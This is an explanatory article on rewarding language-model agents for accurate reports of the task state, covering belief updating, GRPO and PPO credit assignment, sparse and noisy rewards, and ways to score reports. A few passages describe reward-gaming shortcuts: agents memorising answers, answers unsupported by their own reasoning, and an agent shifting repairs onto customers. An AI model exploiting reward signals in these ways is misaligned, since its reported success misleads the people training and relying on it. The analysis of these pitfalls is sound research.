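# Rewarding Correct State Perception Instead of Final Outcomes When Training Language-Model Agents

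## What does it mean to reward a model for perceiving the state?

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually the score depends only on the result, such as whether the code passes its tests. A perception reward is an additional reward, given during the task, for how well the model's account of the current situation matches the facts or what the evidence so far supports. The idea matters most for agents, which are models that act over many turns by running code, browsing or questioning a user, because an agent can misjudge its situation many turns before the task visibly fails.

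### Episodes and rewards

An episode is one full attempt at a task. At each turn, the model receives an observation, such as a web page or an error log, and responds with an action. The state is the set of current facts that matter for choosing the next action, and the observation may show only part of it. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far.

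A terminal reward is given once, at the end of the episode, for the outcome, while a process reward is given for an intermediate step. A perception reward is a process reward for a state report, the text a model generates to describe the state. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tradeoff between terminal and process rewards. Automatic checks of a final answer give clear results, but they are too sparse to correct the intermediate steps. Step-by-step scoring shows where an attempt starts to go wrong, but it needs a reliable label for every step.

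In an invented example, a repair agent faces four machines, A to D, exactly one of which is faulty. On each turn the agent may inspect a machine, which reliably shows whether it is faulty, or repair one, which ends the episode. Inspecting uses a turn but carries no other penalty. The terminal reward is 1 if the agent repairs the faulty machine and 0 if it repairs any other. The agent has inspected A and B and found that neither is faulty. The fault is in C, but the agent cannot know that yet.

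### Partial observability and belief

The task is partially observable because the agent cannot see which machine is faulty. The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, a reward, the probabilities of how actions change the state, and the probabilities of what the agent observes afterwards. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) divide the agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and a policy chooses an action from that belief. They point out that a robot using only its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same.

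The state estimator applies Bayes' rule. If the agent held belief b, took action a and then observed o, its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action turns state s into s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of seeing o once the world is in s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the repair task the fault stays where it is, so T drops out. The agent starts with 1/4 on each machine. Finding A sound leaves 1/3 on each of the other three, and finding B sound leaves 1/2 on C and 1/2 on D. This is the exact posterior, the belief that all the evidence so far supports. If the inspection missed a fault one time in ten, the same two readings would leave about 4.5% on each of A and B and 45.5% on each of C and D.

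Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example in which the state changes. A robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. Each move has a 90% chance of going the intended way and otherwise goes the opposite way. At first, the robot considers the three non-goal squares equally likely. After it moves east once and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same observation, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot now has a fairly good idea of where it is, even though it saw the same thing both times, because it updates its belief using both its actions and its observations.

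A belief computed this way can replace the whole history. It is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, further details of the past add no information about the present state. For example, whether the repair agent inspected A or B first makes no difference to what it should do now. This holds only if the belief is a full set of probabilities and the agent's model of the world is right. A single best guess isn't enough. If C and D are equally likely to need repair, the agent has reason to inspect one of them first, but recording only "probably C" could lead it to repair C without inspecting either.

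Most language-model agents keep no such belief. They act on the full transcript, which grows with every turn and fills up with details that no longer matter. *PABU* (2026) proposes training a model to write a compact text belief and act on that instead. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out that even when two transcripts support exactly the same posterior, a language model may act differently on them because they differ in wording, order or length. They propose computing the posterior outside the model and showing the model only that. This requires knowing T and O, which is possible for four machines but seldom for a web browser or a hospital patient.

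Estimating the current state also differs from predicting the next observation. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to estimate the current state and predict the next one. An agent with the right belief and the right model of its inspections can compute the probability of each observation, Pr(o | a, b) in the formula, but an agent can predict an observation correctly without having the right belief. If the repair agent inspects A a second time, the result is certain to be "sound", and a model could predict that with no view about C and D. Predictions are easier to check in practice, because the next observation shows whether they were right. Checking a state report requires a person or program that knows the true state or can compute the posterior.

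### What each reward pays

At this point, the repair agent has received no terminal reward because it has not yet made a repair, but it can already receive a perception reward. One simple rule sets this reward equal to the probability that the agent's report assigns to the machine that is actually faulty. The table shows how four attempts continue from this point.

| Attempt | State report after two inspections | What the agent does next | Terminal reward | Perception reward for the report |
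|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C or D, even odds | Inspects C, then repairs C | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | C or D, even odds | Repairs C at once | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | C or D, even odds | Repairs D at once | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A, for certain | Repairs A | 0 | 0 |

Attempts 2 and 3 have the same knowledge and take the same gamble, so the perception reward treats them alike, while their terminal rewards differ only by luck. But the perception reward for this report gives attempt 1 no credit for checking before it repairs, although checking raises the chance of success from one half to certainty. Over many episodes, the terminal reward would favor checking, because agents that check would earn 1 every time and agents that gamble would earn 0.5 on average. The perception rule would also give the full 1 to a report of "C, for certain", though the evidence doesn't support it. A rule that compared the report with the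 exact posterior would score it lower.

Training turns rewards into updates by way of an advantage, a number for how much better an attempt did than some baseline. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for language models, the baseline comes from other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, and attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

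where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. For the terminal rewards in the table the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which the attempts mostly agree, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. In a group of eight with a single success, that success gets an advantage of about 2.6.

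*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt receives the same advantage. Training therefore discourages the correct report in attempt 3 as strongly as the false report in attempt 4. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

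*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from each point in an episode. PPO uses these predictions as its baseline, so its advantages can differ from one token to the next even when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. However, the critic is another large model to train, and its predictions can be wrong.

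### Rewards that resemble a perception reward

Several other process rewards look similar but are given for something else. A reward for good actions, for example, would credit attempt 1 for inspecting C, whatever the model had written about the machines. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's action selection, which determines what evidence arrives, from its belief tracking, which absorbs that evidence. In one of their test tasks, a simulated medical interview, they measure action selection by the number of new clinical facts each question draws out. They measure belief tracking by how far the model's score for the right answer pulls ahead of its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other, for instance by asking an excellent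 question and ignoring the reply.

An agent earns a progress reward when it raises its chance of finishing the task. The repair agent's first two inspections raised its chance of a correct repair from 1/4 to 1/2, so they would earn a progress reward. Inspecting A again would not earn one, but an accurate report afterwards would still earn a perception reward. Liu and colleagues find a related difference among models that score reasoning steps. Some learn to predict a step's expected contribution to a correct final answer, while others learn to assess whether the step itself is correct.

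Correctness in that second sense is closer to perception, and the two aren't always easy to separate. Suppose the model misreads the inspection of B as showing a fault and concludes that A, C and D must be sound. The inference is valid, since exactly one machine is faulty. A judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last would approve it, but a perception reward would give no credit because the model reported the fault in the wrong place. A judge that also checked the premises against the inspection log would catch the error, but it would then be checking much the same thing as a perception reward.

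Rewarding an *improvement* in belief rewards both the agent's choice of action and how it updates on the result. Zou and colleagues define the quality of a belief as the probability it gives to the true state, and they track how that probability changes from turn to turn. For a repair agent that updates correctly, it rises from 1/4 to 1/3 to 1/2. Each rise requires both an informative inspection and a faithful update. To measure action selection by itself, they replace the model's updates with exact Bayesian ones and calculate how much the belief would have improved.

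### Belief rewards before language models

Researchers in planning and robotics rewarded beliefs well before anyone trained a language model this way. An ordinary POMDP rewards states and actions, so it cannot directly reward an agent for knowing something. In 2010 Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, proposed the ρPOMDP, whose reward is a function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action. Their main example is negative entropy, which is lowest when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain. On their scale, the four-machine task starts at 0 bits, reaches 0.42 after the first inspection and 1 after the second, and ends at 2 once the agent knows where the fault is. They also proved that if ρ is convex in the belief, as measures of certainty generally are, then the value of acting optimally is convex too, so existing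 planning algorithms need only limited changes.

They cite earlier attempts, including work on sensor management from 2007, work on active perception from 2008, and a 2002 survey of robotics that set a weighted sum of uncertainty and cost as the goal. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) describes the solution methods of that early period as mostly ad hoc. *Decision-theoretic planning under uncertainty with information rewards for active cooperative perception* (Spaan, Veiga and Lima, 2015) later built information rewards into planning for cooperative perception.

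Araya-López and colleagues also addressed the objection that information is only a means to an end, so a properly specified task should reward only what the agent does with it. The objection applies equally to language models. The researchers replied that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance or exploring an unknown area, where nobody can say in advance how the findings will be used. That is a fair defence for surveillance but a weaker one for the repair task, where the use of the information is clear and a perception reward is justified only if it leads to better repairs.

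*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) still uses this approach. It analyses a problem with two equally likely states, one action that observes and two that commit. The repair agent faces the same problem after two inspections. The reward for observing is the expected information gain minus a penalty, while the reward for committing is only the expected task reward.

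In all this planning work, the program computes the belief by Bayes' rule, so certainty is based on evidence. A language model writes its own belief and can claim certainty without evidence. Negative entropy would still give the report in attempt 4, "A, for certain", the full 2 bits. A perception reward for a language model therefore has to depend on whether the report is right. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) had already rewarded correctness in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, giving 1 at every step for a correct prediction of the unknown variable and 0 for a wrong one. This requires the true answer during training but no explicit belief. They proved that, after a constant shift, the expected reward differs from negative entropy by at most log(e + n − 1) − 1 for n possible values. For four machines, this bound is 0.74, while entropy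 ranges from 0 to 1.39 in the same natural-log units, so the approximation is usable but rather loose.

In image experiments where an agent looked at parts of a picture and had to say what it showed, rewards throughout the episode worked better than a single reward at the end. However, the system used one network to make the predictions, which it learned from labelled data, and another to choose where to look, which received the reward. In a language-model agent, the same weights usually write the report of the state and choose the action, so rewarding the report also changes how the agent acts.

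## What does a model learn about the state from final rewards alone?

An agent that tracks the state correctly should succeed more often, so final rewards already encourage good perception to some extent. The argument for scoring state reports separately is that successes can be too rare to learn from, and that each outcome depends on much besides perception.

### Rewards that are too rare

Suppose an agent succeeds on 2% of its attempts. That is not an extreme figure for a long task: an agent that must get ten steps right in a row, and gets each one right 68% of the time, also succeeds about 2% of the time. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. With eight attempts in a group, the probability that all of them fail is

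0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

The model therefore learns nothing from about 85% of groups, and on average it takes nearly seven groups, or 54 attempts, to get one that contains a success. With 64 attempts per group, the share of groups with no success falls to 27%, but each group requires eight times as many attempts. A higher initial success rate helps more, since at 20% only 17% of groups of eight fail entirely.

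No group size helps when the success rate is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. The book recommends easier tasks, a gradual increase in difficulty, and a check before training that groups contain mixed results, all without changing the reward.

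Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more detailed rewards could help the model learn in such a run. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named tip. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never succeeded. Training on outcomes alone failed, as expected, and so did three methods meant for hard tasks: one that estimates how much each step changes the chance of success, one that rewards progress as measured by a second model's chance of finishing, and one that trains for at least one success among several attempts. All four approaches worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model's initial success rate was about 20%.

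Two of these methods value a step by completing the attempt many times from that point and counting successes. They failed because no completion succeeded, which gave every step a value of zero. A perception reward would not have this problem, because a checker can mark a state report right or wrong even when every attempt fails. Step-level signals do not guarantee learning, though. When Prakash and Buvanesh measured progress with stronger models that solved the task 65% and 85% of the time, at least half of the steps received a non-zero advantage, yet the trained model still failed and often ended up repeating characters.

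The model did learn to solve the large graphs from outcome rewards alone when half the training examples were easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. But the easier graphs had to require the same skill. The model learned to explore only two branches when the easier graphs had two, and to look up the answer without searching when their branches were very short.

Sparse rewards can also work without such help if the model is already fairly good. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles by drawing the solution frame by frame. A reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise raised success on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, where the player joins coloured dots with paths that don't cross, success stayed at about 2.5%. Training used groups of 16 attempts,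 so if all the puzzles had been equally hard, roughly a third of the groups would have contained a success. Occasional successes were apparently not enough for the model to improve. A reward with partial credit raised success on FlowFree to 7.9%, but on mazes it did no better than the all-or-nothing reward.

A model can still learn from final rewards when its starting success rate is low. In *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.5% of the test puzzles in SynLogic, a collection of logic problems, before training and 42.6% after training with correct final rewards. The training puzzles came from an easier set, and the training program sampled again when a batch had too few groups with mixed results.

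### Rewards that depend on luck

Now suppose that successes are common but depend partly on luck. An agent that perceives the state correctly wins 60% of its episodes, and an agent that perceives it wrongly wins 40%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of episodes of each kind that an experimenter would need to detect the difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

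Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n is about 94. If perception matters less and the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, n rises to about 390. A program that compares the state report with the true state can find the error from a single report.

This measures how weak the signal is, not how long learning takes, because training doesn't require statistical significance. In a group where half the attempts perceive correctly, about half of all attempts win, so each win again gets an advantage of +1 and each loss −1. Attempts with correct perception have an average advantage of +0.2, which pushes the model in the right direction, but training still discourages the two in five that lose.

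*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a closely related problem, training with a checker that makes mistakes. The key quantity is

J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

When J is above zero, noise mainly slows learning. At zero, the reward no longer distinguishes right from wrong. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced that boundary. The terminal reward in the example above checks perception poorly. It passes 60% of correct perceptions and 40% of wrong ones, so J is only 0.2, though still positive.

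Language models sometimes improve even when J is zero. Wu and colleagues trained two models with correct, random and incorrect rewards. The table gives some of their results as percentages of problems solved. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Operation is a set of puzzles that define new arithmetic operations.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
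|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Random rewards contain no information about the task, so any gain from them must come from abilities the model already had. Wu and colleagues find such gains mainly on problems the model could often solve before training when given several tries. A rising score under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to perceive anything new.

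The effect of having some wrong labels also depends on the model and the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models still improved on new mathematics and science problems after training with some wrong labels. Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph problems got worse once half the labels were wrong. The Llama models' reward during training rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the answers.

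A similar pattern appeared with correct labels but only eight training problems. A Llama model came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH500, while a Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7. The models that reached high rewards quickly tended to give correct answers after reasoning that did not support those answers.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. With 50% label noise, five refinements of GRPO did no better than GRPO itself, and all did worse than training on clean data. On a set of competition problems, the models trained on noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving. Fixes from elsewhere in machine learning are hard to apply here. One standard correction estimates how often each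 class is mistaken for another, but *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that this makes little sense when a wrong answer can be almost anything.

These experiments vary how accurately a program grades a finished answer. An agent's luck over many turns is a different source of noise, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

### Measuring whether reward teaches the state

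An experimenter can't tell from a rising reward whether a network has learned the state. Checking this requires a task whose state the experimenter knows at every step. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) builds such tasks from finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the machine ends in an accepting state, which for parity means an even count.

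The symbols fully determine the state, so a perfect observer would never be uncertain. The tasks therefore test whether an agent can compute and remember the state, not whether it can weigh incomplete evidence.

Allchin divides the agent's success rate by the best rate that any agent could achieve. If c is the probability that the agent controls a step, δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, and r steps remain, the best achievable chance of success is

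V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

V(q, 0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. In the parity task, an agent that knows the state can guarantee success if it controls the last symbol, and succeeds half the time if it doesn't. The best average success rate is therefore 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so its normalised reward is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

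Allchin tests whether the network has learned the state by training a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity. The probe's score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. When Allchin trains the same kind of network directly on the true states, it reaches 100% accuracy, so lack of capacity would not explain a failure to learn the state from rewards.

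The main results are for small recurrent networks, with about 63,000 parameters, that Allchin trained from scratch with PPO and with A2C, a simpler and weaker algorithm. Each algorithm either gave every step full credit for the final reward or gave earlier steps less. In the "remainder" task, the network must decide whether a binary number is divisible by three, so the state is the remainder so far. Random play earns 0.48 on that task.

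| Training method | Parity: reward | Parity: probe score | Remainder: reward | Remainder: probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, less credit for early steps | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, less credit for early steps | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

On parity, A2C did no better than random play and learned almost nothing about the state. PPO improved on both counts, though its probe scores stayed well below the roughly +0.46 and +0.60 that direct training on the state can reach. Training A2C for five times as long solved the remainder task, raising the reward to 0.95 and the probe score to +0.34, but made no difference on parity. Before running the PPO experiments, Allchin had written down two possible explanations for A2C's failure: a weak algorithm or the sparse reward itself.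 The results supported the first explanation, so Allchin dropped the claim that sparse rewards cannot teach the state.

But the reward also mattered. When Allchin added a reward at each step for the change in the best achievable chance of success, the probe scores reached +0.30 on parity and +0.35 on the remainder task.

Allchin then made the remainder task harder by increasing the divisor k, which is also the number of states. The last column below compares PPO's probe score with that of a network also trained directly to predict the true state (an auxiliary loss).

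| States (k) | Reward | Probe score | Share of the directly trained network's probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | +0.26 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.36 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.24 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.30 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.33 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.19 | 31% |

The decline is uneven, and the margins of error are wide because each row has only five runs. But the auxiliary loss barely changed the reward for two or three states and raised it by 0.43 for eleven. In these tasks, training directly on the state helped most when the model learned the least about it from the final reward alone.

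Some automata are hard because of a property that can be checked before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so differences between earlier states are never erased. Parity has this property, but a machine whose state is just the last symbol doesn't, because each new symbol replaces the previous state. Allchin tested 153 new random automata and counted a failure when the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. The pattern held with a more flexible probe and with other cutoffs. Allchin deliberately included many hard automata, so these rates don't show how often the problem would arise in practice.

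Allchin's proposed explanation is that the final reward initially carries little information about the agent's early actions. In the parity task, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent's later choices don't yet respond to what has happened, an early action affects the outcome only when the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An agent that learns to respond to later symbols can escape this limit, so the argument explains a slow start but doesn't show that learning is impossible.

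High reward without knowledge of the state was rare. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe, only two had a normalised reward of at least 0.85, and the median was 0.48. An observer watching only the reward would therefore usually have noticed a problem, but couldn't have identified its cause. On nine tasks with clearly poor rewards, probe scores ranged from +0.03 to +0.65, so some networks lacked the state while others represented it and still acted badly.

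Permutation automata, the hardest structure, may be uncommon in ordinary work. Allchin derived automata from seven real process logs, including logs of procurement, hospital treatment and loan applications. None was a permutation automaton, and the networks could learn all of them. An automaton for the check digit in product barcodes was a permutation automaton, and the probe did no better than chance on it.

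Allchin also ran a preliminary version with Qwen2.5 language models, which had to choose each symbol without first writing any reasoning. He found no case of a model earning high reward without tracking the state. One reason is that the models partly tracked the state before any training. On a five-state task with eight steps, the probe reached 61% accuracy on a 3-billion-parameter model, against 20% for chance, though it fell to near chance at 24 steps. In six runs on a seven-state task, five reached roughly the best achievable reward, and four of those then collapsed to below random play. The probe could still read the state in the two collapsed models that Allchin tested. The study therefore offers little evidence that final rewards produce success without perception in language models. It also did not test agents that track the state in writing, as many do.

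### When asking and updating hold each other back

In Allchin's tasks, the agent receives evidence whatever it does, but many language-model agents have to seek it out. Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that training such agents on final rewards can leave them stuck in "information self-locking", where they ask poor questions and make poor use of the answers.

The repair agent can get stuck because neither better inspections nor better updating is rewarded without the other. If it inspects C but ignores the result, the inspection doesn't improve its chance of success, so training doesn't encourage inspections. If it only re-inspects A, it never gets the evidence that would make careful updating useful.

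Zou and colleagues used final rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on simulated medical interviews and on a task where the agent infers a user's preferences by asking for comparisons. The reward rose in both, but belief tracking improved only a little, and the questions became no more informative. The researchers then kept the agent's questions fixed and replaced its belief updates with ones from hand-written rules or a stronger model. With this change, better questions were much more consistently associated with higher rewards, which suggests that the agent's poor updates had hidden the value of its good questions.

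Replacing every answer from the simulated patient with "Unknown" reduced accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, but only from 61.00% to 55.50% after training. Training had made the agent better at diagnosis but less dependent on what the patient told it. Part of this reduced dependence could be harmless if the agent had learned to draw more from the initial case description. But the agent also stuck to its first judgment more often, and its consistency score rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

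The paper's mathematical model describes both abilities with a single number each. I measures how informative the agent's actions are, and C measures how well it absorbs evidence. While both are low, one update with learning rate η can improve them by at most roughly

ΔI ≤ η · α · C

ΔC ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If C is close to zero, the agent's questions can hardly improve, and if both are close to zero, neither can its updating. Under these assumptions, Zou and colleagues derive a minimum number of updates before the agent can escape. The trap is slow to leave but not permanent.

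Their remedy, AREW, labels individual decisions as good or bad. A question is good if it brings out new evidence. A belief update is good if the agent's stated confidence in the true answer rises, which is very close to what a perception reward measures. AREW leaves the final reward unchanged but raises the advantage of good decisions and lowers that of bad ones, by amounts that cancel out over the episode.

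On one version of the preference task, ordinary PPO scored 18.3%. Labelling the questions raised this to 32.0%, and labelling the belief updates as well raised it to 80.3%. In the medical interviews, the three scores were 50.5%, 57.3% and 61.3%. Across two models and seven tasks, adding the belief labels beat labelling questions alone in 11 of 14 comparisons. One exception was an easy troubleshooting task, where the score fell from 43.7% to 41.0%.

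These scores probably vary a good deal between runs. On the preference task, the score was 40.0% when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, but 65.0% when they flipped 20%. With half of them flipped, the labels contain no information and the paper's theory predicts no benefit, yet the score was 30.3%, 12 points above ordinary PPO. A gain of 62 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be.

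Zou and colleagues also tried using the same labels as ordinary rewards at each step. With accurate labels, this scored 73.7%, not far below AREW's 80.3%, so most of the benefit came from having the labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, ordinary rewards scored 32.3% and AREW scored 65.0%.

A more realistic shortcut appeared on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. As a 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained with ordinary PPO, it increasingly guided customers through telephone repairs and used its own tools less. Over 70 training steps, AREW reached an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for PPO. The labels here came from failed tool calls and progress towards the expected actions, so the result supports step-by-step feedback on actions but does not test feedback on beliefs.

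### When a mistaken belief spoils the rest of an attempt

An earlier paper by the same group, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), looks at what happens within a single long attempt. It assumes that an agent's errors in updating its belief grow as that belief moves away from the truth. Under this assumption, it proves that beyond some point the belief on average stops getting closer to the truth. From then on, the agent tends to repeat itself or ask useless questions.

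The wasted turns also distort the credit given to earlier actions. Suppose the repair agent's critic predicts a 25% chance of success at the start and 50% after two useful inspections. The agent then becomes confused, repeats itself for many turns and repairs the wrong machine. PPO implementations often calculate an action's advantage by adding up the changes in the critic's prediction from that action onward, including the final drop to the actual outcome, which is 0 for a failed repair. In the simplest case, the first inspection gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so training discourages a good action. If the calculation had stopped after the second inspection, its advantage would have been 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25.

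The remedy, called T³, stops a training attempt when the agent no longer seems to be making progress. The signs depend on the task. In a number-guessing game, T³ stops the attempt when the agent guesses a number that earlier feedback has ruled out. In a task of identifying hidden logic circuits, it stops after three turns that eliminate no candidates. In preference estimation, it stops when the agent's estimate moves away from the true preferences twice in a row, which requires knowing the true preferences during training.

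With Qwen2.5-7B, T³ raised PPO's score on the circuit task from 61.7% to 77.8% and GRPO's score on number guessing from 61.3% to 91.4%. The largest gain was in film recommendation, from 14.7% to 55.7%, with GSPO, another algorithm that compares groups of attempts. Some gains were negligible. For example, GRPO's score on preference estimation rose from 51.7% to 52.3%. Stopping early also reduced the text generated in training by up to 34%.

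Some of the benefit may come from shorter attempts. On the circuit task, stopping at random with a 10% chance at each step raised PPO's score to 69.0%, a gain nearly half as large as T³'s with its three-turn rule. Random stopping was much less reliable, though, and a 50% chance at each step reduced the score to 13.2%. On preference estimation, the best random rule reached 44.7%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary PPO and 49.0% for T³. Recognising when the agent has lost track therefore seems to help beyond shortening attempts. But T³ never rewards a correct belief, so these results support the diagnosis more directly than they support rewarding correct perception.

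T³ also helped some models much more than others. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little, while a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained the most. Zou and colleagues suggest that weaker models lose track so early that stopping the attempt then leaves little useful behaviour to reinforce.

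## How can a model's perception of the state be scored?

Rewarding a model's state reports requires choosing what to compare them with, either the true state or the exact posterior, and how to turn the comparison into a number. These choices matter because training pushes the model towards whatever reports score well, even if they are overconfident or vague.

In the repair example, the agent has inspected A and B and found them sound, so the fault is equally likely to be in C or D.

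### Matching the simulator's record

Exact match is the simplest standard. The simulator stores each fact as a variable, the model fills in the same fields, and a program gives credit for each field that matches. Wang and colleagues take the correct values from their simulators, using the grid positions of the player, boxes and targets in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the names and coordinates of objects for a robot arm.

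Exact match takes almost no compute, but it handles wording and uncertainty poorly. A strict program would reject "machine C" if the record says "C". If it accepts only a single machine, "C or D" always scores 0, while guessing one of the two scores 1 half the time, so the repair agent would learn to guess.

F1, a common measure, gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of named items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the report names). The report "C or D" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3 whichever machine is faulty. Guessing one machine averages 1/2, so the honest report now scores higher. But if the evidence favoured C by 70 to 30, naming C alone would average 0.7 and score higher than naming both. Under F1, a model does best by dropping the alternative as soon as it is more than two-thirds sure.

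### Judges and checklists

Free-text reports need a more flexible scoring method. A second language model can judge them by comparing each report with a written description of the hidden state. Wang and colleagues use this method, as does *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues first tried CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, but it was too insensitive to spatial detail.

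A judge adds a model call at every turn. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* that training one model took 120.1 GPU-hours with a judge and a critic, and 74.2 with their own method, which uses neither. The critic accounts for part of that difference.

A judge's mistakes also affect the reward. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified form of training in which a checker marks every action. They prove that the error in the average update is at most G · ε, where ε is the share of actions the checker marks wrongly and G is a limit on how much one action can change the model's weights. Halving the checker's error rate therefore halves this bound. The same reasoning should apply to state reports, which are also text the model generates. Small errors can still do harm if they are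 consistent, because a judge that always accepts vague descriptions pushes every update in the same direction.

A checklist replaces the open-ended judgement with short questions that have known answers. For geometry problems, Cho, Park and Park (2026) use questions such as what length the diagram marks on a certain side (*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*). A program can compare the answers with the key, so most of the work is in writing the questions. In the paper, a language model writes them, with instructions to leave out any that are irrelevant to the problem, can be answered from the text without the image, or require calculation. Similar exclusions would make sense for the repair agent. Asking how many more inspections it needs, for example, would test planning as well as perception.

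Short checklists are unreliable because a model can get one or two questions right by luck. Cho and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that the model's underlying accuracy exceeds 70%, starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. The reward is positive if the model gets more than 70% of the list right and negative otherwise, and its size reflects the confidence of that estimate. Their formula gives a reward of 0.02 for one correct answer out of one, 0.52 for three out of three, and 0.96 for ten out of ten. If the list has one question and the model gets it wrong, the reward is -0.82, because the starting assumption puts most of the probability below 70%.

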